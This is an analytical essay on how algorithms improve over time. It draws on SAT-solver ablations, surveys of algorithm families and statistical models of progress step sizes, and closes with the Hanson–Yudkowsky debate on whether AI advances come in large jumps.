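The 2023 winner was not based on Kissat, but the winners since then have been. In 2024, a new version of Kissat won all three main-track gold medals, and the runners-up came from earlier versions of the same solver (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*). The 2025 winner, another descendant of Kissat, solved 327 of 400 formulas (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner paired Kissat with a program called satsuma-iter and solved 276 (KIT, 2026). The organisers change the formulas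 every year and moved to new machines in 2025, so the lower number does not mean that solvers got worse.

### Removing one component at a time

Comparing whole solvers cannot separate the effect of clause learning from the effects of other changes. Katebi and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributes. They tested the 2010 version of MiniSat on 1,000 formulas from 12 fields, including chip verification, planning and cryptanalysis. The order of clauses and variables can affect the running time, so they shuffled each formula in ten ways. They limited each of the 10,000 runs to 1,000 seconds.

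| Version of MiniSat | Runs solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,068 | – |
| Without restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Counters instead of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| GRASP's rule for guesses instead of Chaff's | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Without clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

A restart abandons all current guesses and begins the search again, keeping the learned clauses, in case an early guess was a bad one.

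Clause learning mattered about twice as much as the rule for choosing guesses and far more than the other two components. Its importance varied widely between fields. On circuit-testing formulas, MiniSat solved all 1,000 runs with clause learning and 965 without it. On software verification, removing clause learning cut the number of runs solved from 1,006 of 1,200 to 336, and on network configuration from 87 of 100 to none.

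The version without clause learning still differed from a plain DPLL solver. It analysed every conflict, because Chaff's rule needs the result to update its scores, and then discarded the learned clause. It therefore did all the computation for the analysis but kept only one of the benefits. It could also no longer jump back over irrelevant guesses, so the 4,231 lost runs reflect the loss of both the clauses and the jumps.

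The measured benefit of Chaff's rule for choosing guesses depends on what replaces it. MiniSat solved 7,325 runs with completely random guesses, more than it solved with GRASP's rule. Chaff's rule therefore adds 1,743 solved runs over random guessing, compared with 2,136 over GRASP's rule. Part of its apparent benefit over GRASP's rule came from the computation that GRASP's rule spends on constant recounting.

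### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte and colleagues ran both old and new solvers on old and new computers, but the first version of their experiment was seriously flawed because it did not check the solvers' answers. Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus" and gave the example of an unsatisfiable formula that GRASP and Chaff's successor zChaff both reported as satisfiable. zChaff did so within 0.1 seconds and without making a single guess.

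In a corrected version from 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers, dropped both solvers and used three from 2003 instead. The best results out of 200 formulas changed considerably:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 105 | 188 |

New hardware alone and new software alone each added 62 solved formulas. Together they added 145, 17 per cent more than the sum of the separate gains. In the first version the combined gain was more than twice the sum, mostly because GRASP's faulty total of 73 on the old computer had made each separate gain appear too small. The 200-formula limit may now hide some of the interaction, since the best combination solved 188.

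All three solvers from 2003 already used clause learning. The 62 formulas due to software alone therefore reflect progress after that breakthrough, and on this test that progress helped as much as twenty years of better hardware. If we count every formula that at least one solver in a group could solve, hardware is slightly ahead, 134 to 124.

For clause learning itself, the most useful results come from a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth wrote them all in the same plain style, without special tricks for particular hardware:

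| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 6 |
| DPLL with simplification | 12 | 12 |
| Clause learning | 30 | 98 |
| Clause learning with simplification | 36 | 111 |

Twenty years of better hardware did not help DPLL solve any more of these formulas, while the clause-learning solver solved more than three times as many. DPLL would probably have needed far more than 900 seconds for the formulas it failed on, so even a large speedup did not bring them within the limit.

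### Dividing the credit

Knuth's solvers show why there is no single correct answer to how much clause learning contributed. Clause learning on the new computer solves 92 more formulas than DPLL on the old one. If the solver is upgraded first, it adds 24 and the new computer then adds 68. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds nothing and the new solver then adds all 92. Starting from the modern combination, removing clause learning would lose 92 formulas and removing the new computer would lose 68, so the separate losses total 160 although the whole gain was only 92. Averaging over the two orders gives the solver 58 and the computer 34, but this is only a convention for sharing credit.

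Most later advances in SAT solvers similarly depend on clause learning. Chaff's scores come from conflict analysis, MiniSat shortens learned clauses, and Glucose selects which ones to keep. The last two techniques would be of no use in a DPLL solver, which has no learned clauses. This kind of tuning continues today. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) describes a two-stage method, with the first stage based on where a learned clause came from and the second on how the solver uses it. On a set of arithmetic circuit problems, MiniSat solved 22 with the first stage alone, 21 with the second alone and 29 with both.

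Simplifying a formula before the search is an exception. Crediting it separately is reasonable, because it would have been useful even without clause learning. In Knuth's solvers, it let DPLL solve 6 more formulas on each computer, and it let clause learning solve 6 more on one computer and 13 more on the other.

The reverse problem arises when techniques can replace one another. In *Life span of SAT techniques*, Fleury and Kaufmann (2024) switched features of the solver CaDiCaL on and off and tested it on competition formulas from 2009 to 2023. The default version used three of the features under study, including vivification, which tests whether a clause still holds after losing some of its literals. Its yearly results added up to 3,764 solved formulas out of 5,236. The total was 3,753 with all three features removed and 3,776 with only vivification removed.

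Yet vivification was the main new technique in the solver that won in 2017. CaDiCaL has other features that do part of the same job, so removing any one of them makes little difference. Fleury and Kaufmann had expected each feature to help, and concluded that testing features one at a time is a bad idea because they influence one another too much. Ablations can therefore overstate the importance of techniques that depend on each other and make overlapping ones look worthless.

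Estimates of clause learning's share of the gain range from almost nothing to most of it, depending on how it is measured. GRASP's performance on modern formulas suggests that clause learning contributed nothing until Chaff made it fast. In the 2010 version of MiniSat, clause learning accounts for nearly half of all successful runs, and more if it also gets credit for the tuning that depends on it. The MiniSat figure is the better guide to how much a modern solver needs clause learning. The GRASP result is closer to what someone tracking the best available solver in the late 1990s would have seen, first a promising idea and then, a few years later, a sudden improvement from engineering built around it.

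## What do surveys of many algorithms show?

Surveys of many algorithms should be a better guide to the typical algorithm than four famous breakthroughs. However, the two best-known surveys seem to contradict each other. In 2013, Grace found mostly small, steady gains. In 2021, Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve rarely but by large amounts, and that about half of all algorithm families hardly improve at all.

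### Six areas of software

Grace collected whatever performance records were easy to find for SAT solvers, game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulations, planning software and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, and that progress formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. These were her main figures:

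| Area | Typical progress | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% less time each year | Very uneven from one formula to the next |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | A large jump in 2008, then almost nothing until 2013 |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | In one contest, four stones in one year and none in another three |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | No clear jumps |
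| Mixed-integer programs | Speed doubled every year | Some versions gained over five times as much as others |

In Go, a stone is one extra move that the weaker player gets at the start. Hardware probably accounted for about half of the gain in chess and Go, though the estimates are rough.

The SAT figures rest on the most careful measurements. Grace took 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that the organisers of the SAT competition had used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, and compared the fastest solving times. After two years the best solver needed 35 per cent less time on average, or 19 per cent less per year. Times fell by 24 per cent a year for formulas that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9 per cent for those that had taken less than a second. For random formulas her tables give 12 to 29 per cent, so the 5 to 15 per cent in her summary looks low.

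The 35 per cent figure covers very different results for individual formulas. The ratio of new time to old time was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, though a few formulas took two to ten times as long as before. If the spread were perfectly even, one formula in ten would have become at least ten times faster, and that tenth would account for a third of the total gain on a log scale. Averaging the ratios hides this, because a formula that becomes 1,000 times faster lowers the average only slightly more than one that becomes 10 times faster.

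Grace also had to leave out formulas that no solver could finish in the earlier year, because they had no earlier solving time to compare with. Some of the largest gains were probably among them. Her data also start six years after Chaff, so they miss the biggest jump in the field's history.

An older set of SAT timings gives the opposite impression. On one formula, the best time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000x. The timings came from Marques-Silva, one of GRASP's inventors, who had picked formulas that illustrated fast progress. On the large modern test described earlier, GRASP solves fewer formulas than the solver it had supposedly overtaken.

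This is the kind of selection Grace warns about. One of her most dramatic figures, a ten-million-fold gain from algorithms in simulating simple models of magnets, comes from a report that argued for more spending on large simulations. Even fair benchmarks can mislead, because people improve what they can measure. For example, it is easier to test speech recognition under fixed conditions than to measure the range of conditions in which it works, so test scores may rise faster than usefulness. Grace therefore thinks most of her figures overestimate the progress people care about. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) also notes that nobody had updated her figures since 2013, and that progress in machine learning had apparently sped up since.

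### Steps in 113 algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems more systematically. They took 57 textbooks from 11 fields, one per field for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. They included a problem if a textbook author had thought it important enough to discuss, which gave 113 algorithm families. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve each problem exactly.

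An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time. The average family contains eight algorithms, but only the first and an average of 1.44 later ones count. About 70 per cent of the algorithms therefore do not affect the results.

The maximum subarray problem illustrates the method. Given a list of numbers such as −2, 3, 4, −5, 6, the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum, here 3, 4, −5, 6, which add up to 8. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a solution that tries every run and adds each one up from scratch. He soon improved on this, and Michael Shamos found a faster algorithm that splits the list in half, much as merge sort does.

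In 1982 Joseph Kadane needed only one pass through the list. For each number, his method finds the best run that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number added to the best run ending just before it. In the example, these sums are −2, 3, 7, 2 and 8, and the largest is the answer. For a list of a million numbers, the history looks like this:

| Method | Steps | Gain | Share of log gain |
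|---|---|---|---|
| Every run from scratch, n³ | 10¹⁸ | – | – |
| Grenander's improvement, n² | 10¹² | 1,000,000x | 50% |
| Shamos, n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000x | 39% |
| Kadane, n | 10⁶ | 20x | 11% |

All the progress came within five years, and none has come since, because any method has to look at every number at least once. Measured on a log scale, half of the improvement came from replacing a brute-force method that would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. Many algorithm families start with a method like this, so their first improvement looks more impressive than it was in practice.

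To compare families, Sherry and Thompson converted each total gain into a yearly rate:

yearly rate = (steps of the first algorithm ÷ steps of the best one)^(1/years) − 1

They compared the rates with the growth in chip performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
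| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied enormously around the medians. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. About 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth growth of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" in algorithms.

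How Sherry and Thompson grouped algorithms into families seems to matter little. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, had 128 families instead of 113. The three medians were the same, and 13 per cent of the families were in the fastest group.

Progress of this kind has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the families known at the time. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) investigated whether this was because many algorithms were already as good as they could be. Later accounts of this line of work put the share of asymptotically optimal algorithms between half and 64 per cent. In the worst case, those algorithms can be improved only by a constant factor.

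### Does ignoring constant factors matter?

Sherry and Thompson's results would be misleading if better asymptotic running times usually came with much larger constant factors. Only 11 per cent of the papers gave exact step counts, so Sherry and Thompson worked out others from pseudocode, the published outline of an algorithm. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each go through the list once, which makes 4n steps for a list of n items.

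They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families. Including the constants barely changed the size of the improvement. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constant even fell, by 28 per cent on average.

That is reassuring, with two reservations. The missing 35 per cent may well include the worst cases, since complicated algorithms tend to have both large constants and step counts that are hard to work out. Fast matrix multiplication is an obvious candidate. Pseudocode also leaves out most tuning, such as FFTW's gains from better use of memory. The test therefore shows that new algorithms are not usually worse than they look on paper, but it doesn't measure how much programmers gained by improving them afterwards.

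### Why one survey found curves and the other found steps

Grace measured how well programs did on actual tasks, where every gain counts whatever its source. Sherry and Thompson measured the guarantee for the worst possible input. On that measure a constant-factor gain counts as nothing, and so does any trick that helps only with the inputs people usually have. Applied to the problems in the earlier sections, the two approaches give very different histories:

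| Problem | Worst-case guarantee | Programs people ran |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | One huge step in 1979, from exponential to polynomial time | About 3,300x from 1988 to 2004 |
| Mixed-integer programs | Exponential throughout | About 29,000x from 1991 to 2007 |
| SAT | Exponential throughout | From 831 to 3,953 formulas solved on one large test |
| Fourier transforms | One large step, from N² to N log N | One large step, then slow tuning |

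The 1979 step in linear programming was the ellipsoid method, which was too slow to use. Sherry and Thompson's rules would show no effective progress for mixed-integer programs and SAT, because they count any move from one exponential running time to another as zero. They sensibly reason that although going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ is an astronomical gain when n is a billion, no computer could finish either calculation. But this rule leaves out real progress on practical formulas, which are much easier to solve than the worst ones.

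The two surveys also cover different lengths of time. Grace's SAT competition data span only four years, and even at the rate of the 1970s, a given algorithm family would have about an 85 per cent chance of going four years without an asymptotic improvement. She was therefore likely to see mostly tuning, even in a field where large improvements do happen.

So the surveys are compatible, and together they roughly show how much each kind of progress contributes. In the half of the families where the running time hardly changed, any speedup must have come from tuning or from methods that help with typical inputs. In the 14 per cent with the fastest progress, the steps were too large for any plausible amount of tuning to match.

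The families in between are harder to judge because the answer depends on the size of the step. Suppose tuning contributes a factor of 550, the earlier estimate for the primal simplex method. With a million items, going from n² to n log n gains 50,000x, which would be 63 per cent of the combined log gain. Going from n^2.9 to n^2.8, which Sherry and Thompson's survey also counts as an improvement, gains only 4x, or 18 per cent. A factor of 550 is probably too generous for simple algorithms. The arithmetic of the FFT, for instance, improved by only a third after 1965.

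### Newer surveys of memory and approximation

Thompson's group at MIT has since extended the survey to other kinds of progress. The newer studies cover 118 families, nearly the same list as before, so they are not independent checks on the 2021 result.

*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines the working memory that more than 800 algorithms need. Only 14 per cent of the original papers had analysed this, so the researchers derived most of the figures themselves. Nearly 80 per cent of the algorithm families had seen no asymptotic improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. One reason is that there was often little room to improve, since in 84 per cent of all families the best algorithm needs working memory at most proportional to the size of the input. In the roughly 20 per cent of families that did improve, progress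 was often faster than the growth in memory chips' capacity, which was about 24 per cent a year.

A faster algorithm can also need more memory, which a history of running times alone would not show. In the maximum subarray problem, Shamos's faster method needed slightly more memory than the earlier one, and Kadane's then removed the trade-off. Rome and colleagues found that 17 per cent of families still have a trade-off between time and memory, so the best algorithm for those families depends on whether the user is short of time or memory.

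The 2021 survey also covered only algorithms that give exact answers. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines how much faster algorithms become if their answers may be slightly wrong, within a proven limit. About a fifth of the problems benefited. At the problem sizes tested, 85 to 90 per cent showed no noticeable speedup, several improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, and very few fell in between.

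One of the large gains was on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one, in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of stops. The gain was more modest for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Allowing each answer to be up to two links too long reduces the work from about V³ steps for V points to slightly more than V^2.5. With 1,000 points, that is about ten times faster, ignoring constants.

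Li and colleagues found relevant approximation algorithms for only 28 of the 118 problems. They excluded methods whose running time or error nobody had analysed, including rules of thumb that work well in practice. Like the 2021 survey, theirs ignores constant factors, which are large in the fastest approximate methods for the travelling salesman problem. The split between negligible and enormous gains is therefore probably sharper in their data than in the programs people use.

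### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' search for jumps in technology generally. It covers 37 trends, or 38 by another count in the same article, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events each brought more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have, and clearly broke with the previous trend. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons.

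Jumps of this size occurred in 32 per cent of the trends and accounted for 14 per cent of all progress on average, or 16 per cent on a log scale. These rates are only a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps and even offered a bounty for suggestions. The true rates could also be higher, since the researchers covered only short periods of some trends and may have missed jumps outside them.

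The results also depend on judgement. AI Impacts measured 88 departures of at least ten years from the expected trend, but considered only 20 of them clear breaks. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ships to grow exponentially. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if one extends their accelerating curve instead, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

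Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The first was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Every other entry since 2010 had mislabelled at least 25 per cent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in an email, quoted in Grace's 2013 report, that the whole field was stunned. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal.

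I would not put much weight on those figures.

The extrapolation relies on a single yearly change because there were only two competitions. If that change had been half as large on each scale, the three leads would be roughly 7, 9 and 13 years, and the last would exceed the ten-year cutoff.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the best chess program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, taken from a Swedish list that tests programs against one another. The most notable departure from the trend came in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took first place with a rating four years ahead of the trend. The list's organisers had moved to faster computers at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At the trend rate of 50 points a year, subtracting those points would cut the lead to about a year and a half. Software also contributed,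 because Rybka jumped ahead on another list that had kept its hardware the same.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Many of these features were not the main purpose of the product. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds. Running time is usually much closer to what an algorithm's developers are trying to improve, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in software, though Grace presents the pattern as a preliminary observation.

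Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that did not affect the record at first. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop, so ships kept the record for the crossing. In 1919, a modified bomber with enough range crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

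## Why are some advances large and most small?

Small gains in an algorithm sometimes add up until they suddenly become useful, just as gradual improvements in aircraft eventually made it possible to fly across the Atlantic. A single discovery can also bring a large gain, but several things keep most advances small.

### Hidden structure and proved limits

The largest gains tend to come when someone notices that most of a program's work is unnecessary. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay by a programmer, describes a translation routine in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The routine counted how often each pair of French and English words appeared in a sentence and its translation. With 30,000 words in each language, there are 900 million pairs, and the routine checked every pair against all 100,000 sentences, for a total of 90 trillion checks. But a ten-word sentence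 and its translation contain only about 100 pairs. Counting only the pairs in each sentence takes about 10 million steps, nine million times fewer.

The FFT relies on a similar discovery, since its N² products involve only N different powers of W. In physical simulations, many large systems of equations consist mostly of zeros, and skipping the zeros can cut the work from about n³ steps to roughly n. Such gains are large because they remove whole factors of n, and removing one factor cuts the work 1,000-fold when n is 1,000. The essay's rule of thumb is that a better asymptotic running time is either useless in practice or gives a speedup of at least 1,000x. This rule reflects one programmer's experience, and some of the examples were repairs to careless code. The translation fix would not have counted as progress in a survey of the best known algorithms.

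For some problems, mathematical proofs rule out gains of this kind. A sorting method that works by comparing items has to tell apart all the orders in which they might arrive. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A thousand items have 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, and telling them all apart takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no comparison-based method can improve on its worst case by more than about 5 per cent.

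The limit applies only to methods that compare items. Counting sort avoids it by tallying how often each value occurs, which works well when the items are whole numbers from a small range. A limit that people believe in but haven't proved may still be beaten, as OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform showed in 2026.

### Poor first versions and unused ideas

New methods are usually badly implemented at first. The same essay compares two ways of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers. A simple Python program took more than two minutes, while an optimised library took 40 milliseconds, making it over 3,000 times faster. Most of the difference came from compiled code and better use of the cache. Few research programs are that slow, but even a hundredfold handicap can make a better method perform worse than an older one. A slow start also leaves room for years of small improvements,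 since a hundredfold speedup takes 11 or 12 releases at 1.5x each.

Clause learning fits this account well. GRASP solved fewer formulas than its predecessors, Chaff made the idea fast, and two decades of tuning followed. The FFT fits it badly, at least in its arithmetic, which later researchers reduced by only another factor of 1.33. Its first version was already close to the best anyone would manage for decades, probably because the method is so simple and has far fewer parts to improve than a solver.

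Ideas can also pile up unused. The 1998 solver release that brought a tenfold gain drew on about thirty years of published theory. Spread evenly over those years, the gain would have been only 8 per cent a year. A backlog like that takes a long time to build up, and developers can use it only once.

### Waiting for larger problems

If a method's advantage grows with problem size, people may not need it until they have better hardware or more data. The halving step behind the FFT was known for more than twenty years before data records were long enough to make it worthwhile, and its use then jumped.

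The number field sieve also took time to become worthwhile, but the people setting factoring records switched to it while it was only slightly better than the old method, so there was no clear jump in the records. Hardware helps to explain the timing in both cases, but the size of the jump depended more on how long people kept using the old method after the new one had become worthwhile.

### Crowded fields

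When many people work on a problem, somebody is likely to publish each small improvement before it can grow into a large one. If a field's algorithms double in speed every year, a single team publishing once a year would report a 2x gain each time, while twelve teams taking turns, with one publishing each month, would each report a gain of about 6 per cent.

The contest in autumn 2026 to improve OpenAI's first Fourier result is an extreme case. Because so many competitors were refining the same idea, each refinement was tiny, but a better idea still produced a large advance.

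After a surprise, people can also easily decide that the field was not crowded. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight, counting balloons and airships. Anyone who bases a forecast on crowding has to define the field in advance.

### Two distributions of step sizes

A forecaster who can't tell which of these mechanisms will operate next can treat the size of each advance as random. The forecast then depends mostly on how quickly advances become rarer as their size increases.

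Suppose first that log gains follow an exponential distribution with average m. The chance that a step exceeds x is then e^(−x/m), so such steps become about 2.7 times rarer each time x increases by m. To find the largest step's share of the total log gain, we can treat the total as a stick broken at random points and the steps as its pieces. *A Statistical Approach to Broken Stick Problems* (2022) explains the direct link between these pieces and exponential samples.

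CrowdMath (2018), in *The Broken Stick Project*, gives the average length of the longest of n pieces, as a fraction of the stick:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ n

This follows from ordering the pieces by length and dividing them into layers. The first layer is the length of the shortest piece, which all n pieces share. The second is the extra length of the second shortest, which n − 1 pieces share, and so on up to the extra length that only the longest has. Each layer takes up 1/n of the stick on average, so a layer shared by i pieces adds an average of 1/(i × n) to each of them. The longest piece contains every layer, so its average length is the sum of these amounts. For 100 steps, the largest averages 5.2 per cent of the total log gain.

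A power law allows much larger steps. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/√x, so steps 100 times as large are only 10 times as rare. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) cites a proof that, for exponents α between 0 and 1, the ratio of the total to the largest step averages 1/(1 − α) once there are many steps. With α = 0.5, this ratio averages 2. The largest step's average share of the total is more than half, because the average of a ratio's inverse is greater than the inverse of its average. In *The longest excursion of stochastic processes in nonequilibrium systems*, Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2009) calculated that the longest of a run of random time intervals with the same exponent makes up 63 per cent of the total on average.

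If 100 steps made a program a million times faster, typical histories would look like this:

| Distribution of log gains | Largest step | The other 99 together |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.15x | 870,000x |
| Exponential | 2x | 490,000x |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 1,000x | 1,000x |

The contrast is sharper in longer records. With 1,000 steps, the largest step averages 0.75 per cent of the total if step sizes follow an exponential distribution, but still more than half if they follow a power law.

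The next 100 steps have an even chance of including a new record under either distribution, because the largest of 200 steps is equally likely to fall in the first half or the second. The size of the new record differs, however. In the exponential case, the first step to beat the old record is expected to exceed it by one average step, which raises the record from 2x to about 2.4x. In the power-law case, that step has an even chance of a log gain at least four times the old record's, which would mean at least a trillionfold speedup if the old record was 1,000x.

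A power law for log gains must stop holding above some size of gain, because no algorithm can be improved without limit. In the maximum subarray problem with a million numbers, for example, the largest possible gain over the first method was only a trillionfold. Past data may not show where the cutoff is.

The two distributions also differ in how well past progress predicts future progress. With exponential steps, extrapolation is sensible, because the total log gain from the next 100 steps would almost always be within a factor of 1.5 of the total from the last 100. With the power law, it is close to guesswork, because the two totals would differ by more than a factor of ten about 39 per cent of the time.

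### Comparing the distributions with real histories

Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, which gives eleven steps from one version to the next. If the log gains from these steps were exponentially distributed, the largest would average 27 per cent of the total and the second largest 18 per cent. The actual shares were 22 per cent, for the famous tenfold release, and 17 per cent. Each release combined many separate changes, though, which probably made the steps more equal in size.

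The FFT looks very different. Its history has five steps, the replacement of the direct method and four later reductions in arithmetic, and the first accounts for 95 per cent of the log gain at 1,024 samples. If the sizes of five steps were drawn from an exponential distribution, one of them would have a share that large in only about one history in 32,000. These odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the FFT is famous for that first step, but tuning alone would still be very unlikely to produce such a history. It seems more plausible that most steps come from tuning and that an occasional, very large one comes from a change in asymptotic running time.

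An algorithm family with a short history can look dominated by one breakthrough even when nothing unusual has happened. If log gains follow an exponential distribution and a family has had only two improvements, the larger one accounts for 75 per cent of the total log gain on average. Many of the families in Sherry and Thompson's survey had at most two improvements.

Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* starts with video games because they offer more data. In 25 games or game categories with long series of records for the fastest completion, the sizes of the improvements closely followed a power law. Epoch AI then applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, where even the longest series had only about a dozen improvements. The model implies that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones, but the benchmark data were too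 sparse to show whether the power law holds there.

### Hanson's argument and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2018 Hanson used the size of past innovations to argue against the common fear that one AI system will get far ahead of all others. He expected rapid change once AI could do most human jobs, but he expected it to be spread across the world. A team would need an unusually large advance to get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that research on innovation shows most of the value usually comes from many small advances, and that computer science had so far followed the same pattern. He accepted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions, but saw no reason to expect machine learning to be one.

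A reader of Hanson's blog objected that the first nuclear bomb also depended on many small improvements. None of them produced an explosion alone, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson's argument is about how much value each advance adds, which is hard to define when advances are useful only in combination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, had debated the question with Hanson a decade earlier. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) offered a new counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, with no human games or handcrafted features. It used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. After three days it was better than any human, without needing the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. Computer Go had gone from rarely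 threatening professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky took this to show that a simpler and better design could bring very fast gains, even without an AI that improves itself.

Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. He argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 should not much change estimates of the overall distribution of terrorist attacks, and that one big earthquake is weak evidence about earthquakes in general. Two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also thought that broad abilities would require complicated combinations of many tools, so one more powerful tool for a narrow problem was weak evidence about them.

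Data on attack sizes support the comparison with terrorism. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) fitted several distributions to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, leaving out 11 September. They put the chance of at least one attack that large in the period at 11 to 35 per cent, although it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. The attack was therefore not a statistical outlier, but that is because attack sizes have a heavy tail, which is an awkward model for someone who expects AI progress to come mostly in small steps. The wide range of estimates also shows how hard it is to forecast rare events, even with thousands of observations.

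How much a single large advance should change a forecast depends on how many ordinary ones came with it. If a large advance is one whose log gain is at least ten times the median, an exponential distribution produces about 0.1 per hundred steps. A power law with exponent 1.4, roughly what Clauset and Woodard found for terrorist attacks, produces about 2, and one with exponent 0.5 produces about 16. Seeing exactly one in a hundred steps would be strong evidence against an exponent of 0.5 but would not rule out 1.4. Hanson was right that one example cannot settle the matter, but it should worry a forecaster who had assumed exponential steps.

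AlphaGo may not have been such a large step. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky seemed to be overestimating the jump. He asked whether neural networks had even made a noticeable difference to the long-term trend in chess programs.

### What citations and patents show

Hanson proposed a test that could change his mind. If machine learning progresses in larger steps than other fields, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. He quoted a *Science* article reporting that citation counts, divided by the average for each paper's field and year, follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he went further and said that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any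 field.

A few weeks after proposing the test, Hanson raised an objection to it. Citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field instead of how large it is. Suppose each field's best paper of the year always gets 1,000 citations and its second best gets 500. A field where the best advance is worth 1.1x would then have the same citation counts as one where it is worth 1,000x. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it. But the *Science* article gives some reason to take the objection seriously. It describes a model in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many, which could produce a similar citation curve in every field, however much the advances differed.

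Hanson suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant, but those data support his view less. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, looked at eight sets of inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10 per cent of each set captured between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns, compared with 33 per cent under an exponential distribution. Returns were so uneven that even a large portfolio of projects could not average out the risk.

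In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated a power-law exponent of about 0.7 for the tail of patent returns and between 3 and 5 for the tail of patent citations. By Nguyen's formula, an exponent of 0.7 means that total returns average only 3.3 times the largest single return. With exponents of 3 to 5, the most cited patent's share of all citations shrinks towards zero as the number of patents grows.

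Citations do seem to reflect value. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, surveyed the owners of 964 inventions and found that patents renewed for their full term had significantly more citations than those allowed to lapse early. But patents differ much less in citations than in value. If citations rise as a fixed power of value, Silverberg and Verspagen's exponents imply that a patent worth 1,000 times as much as another gets only about three to five times as many citations. Hanson's test could still reveal a field with unusually large advances, since its citations should also be more concentrated than other fields', though by much less than its value.

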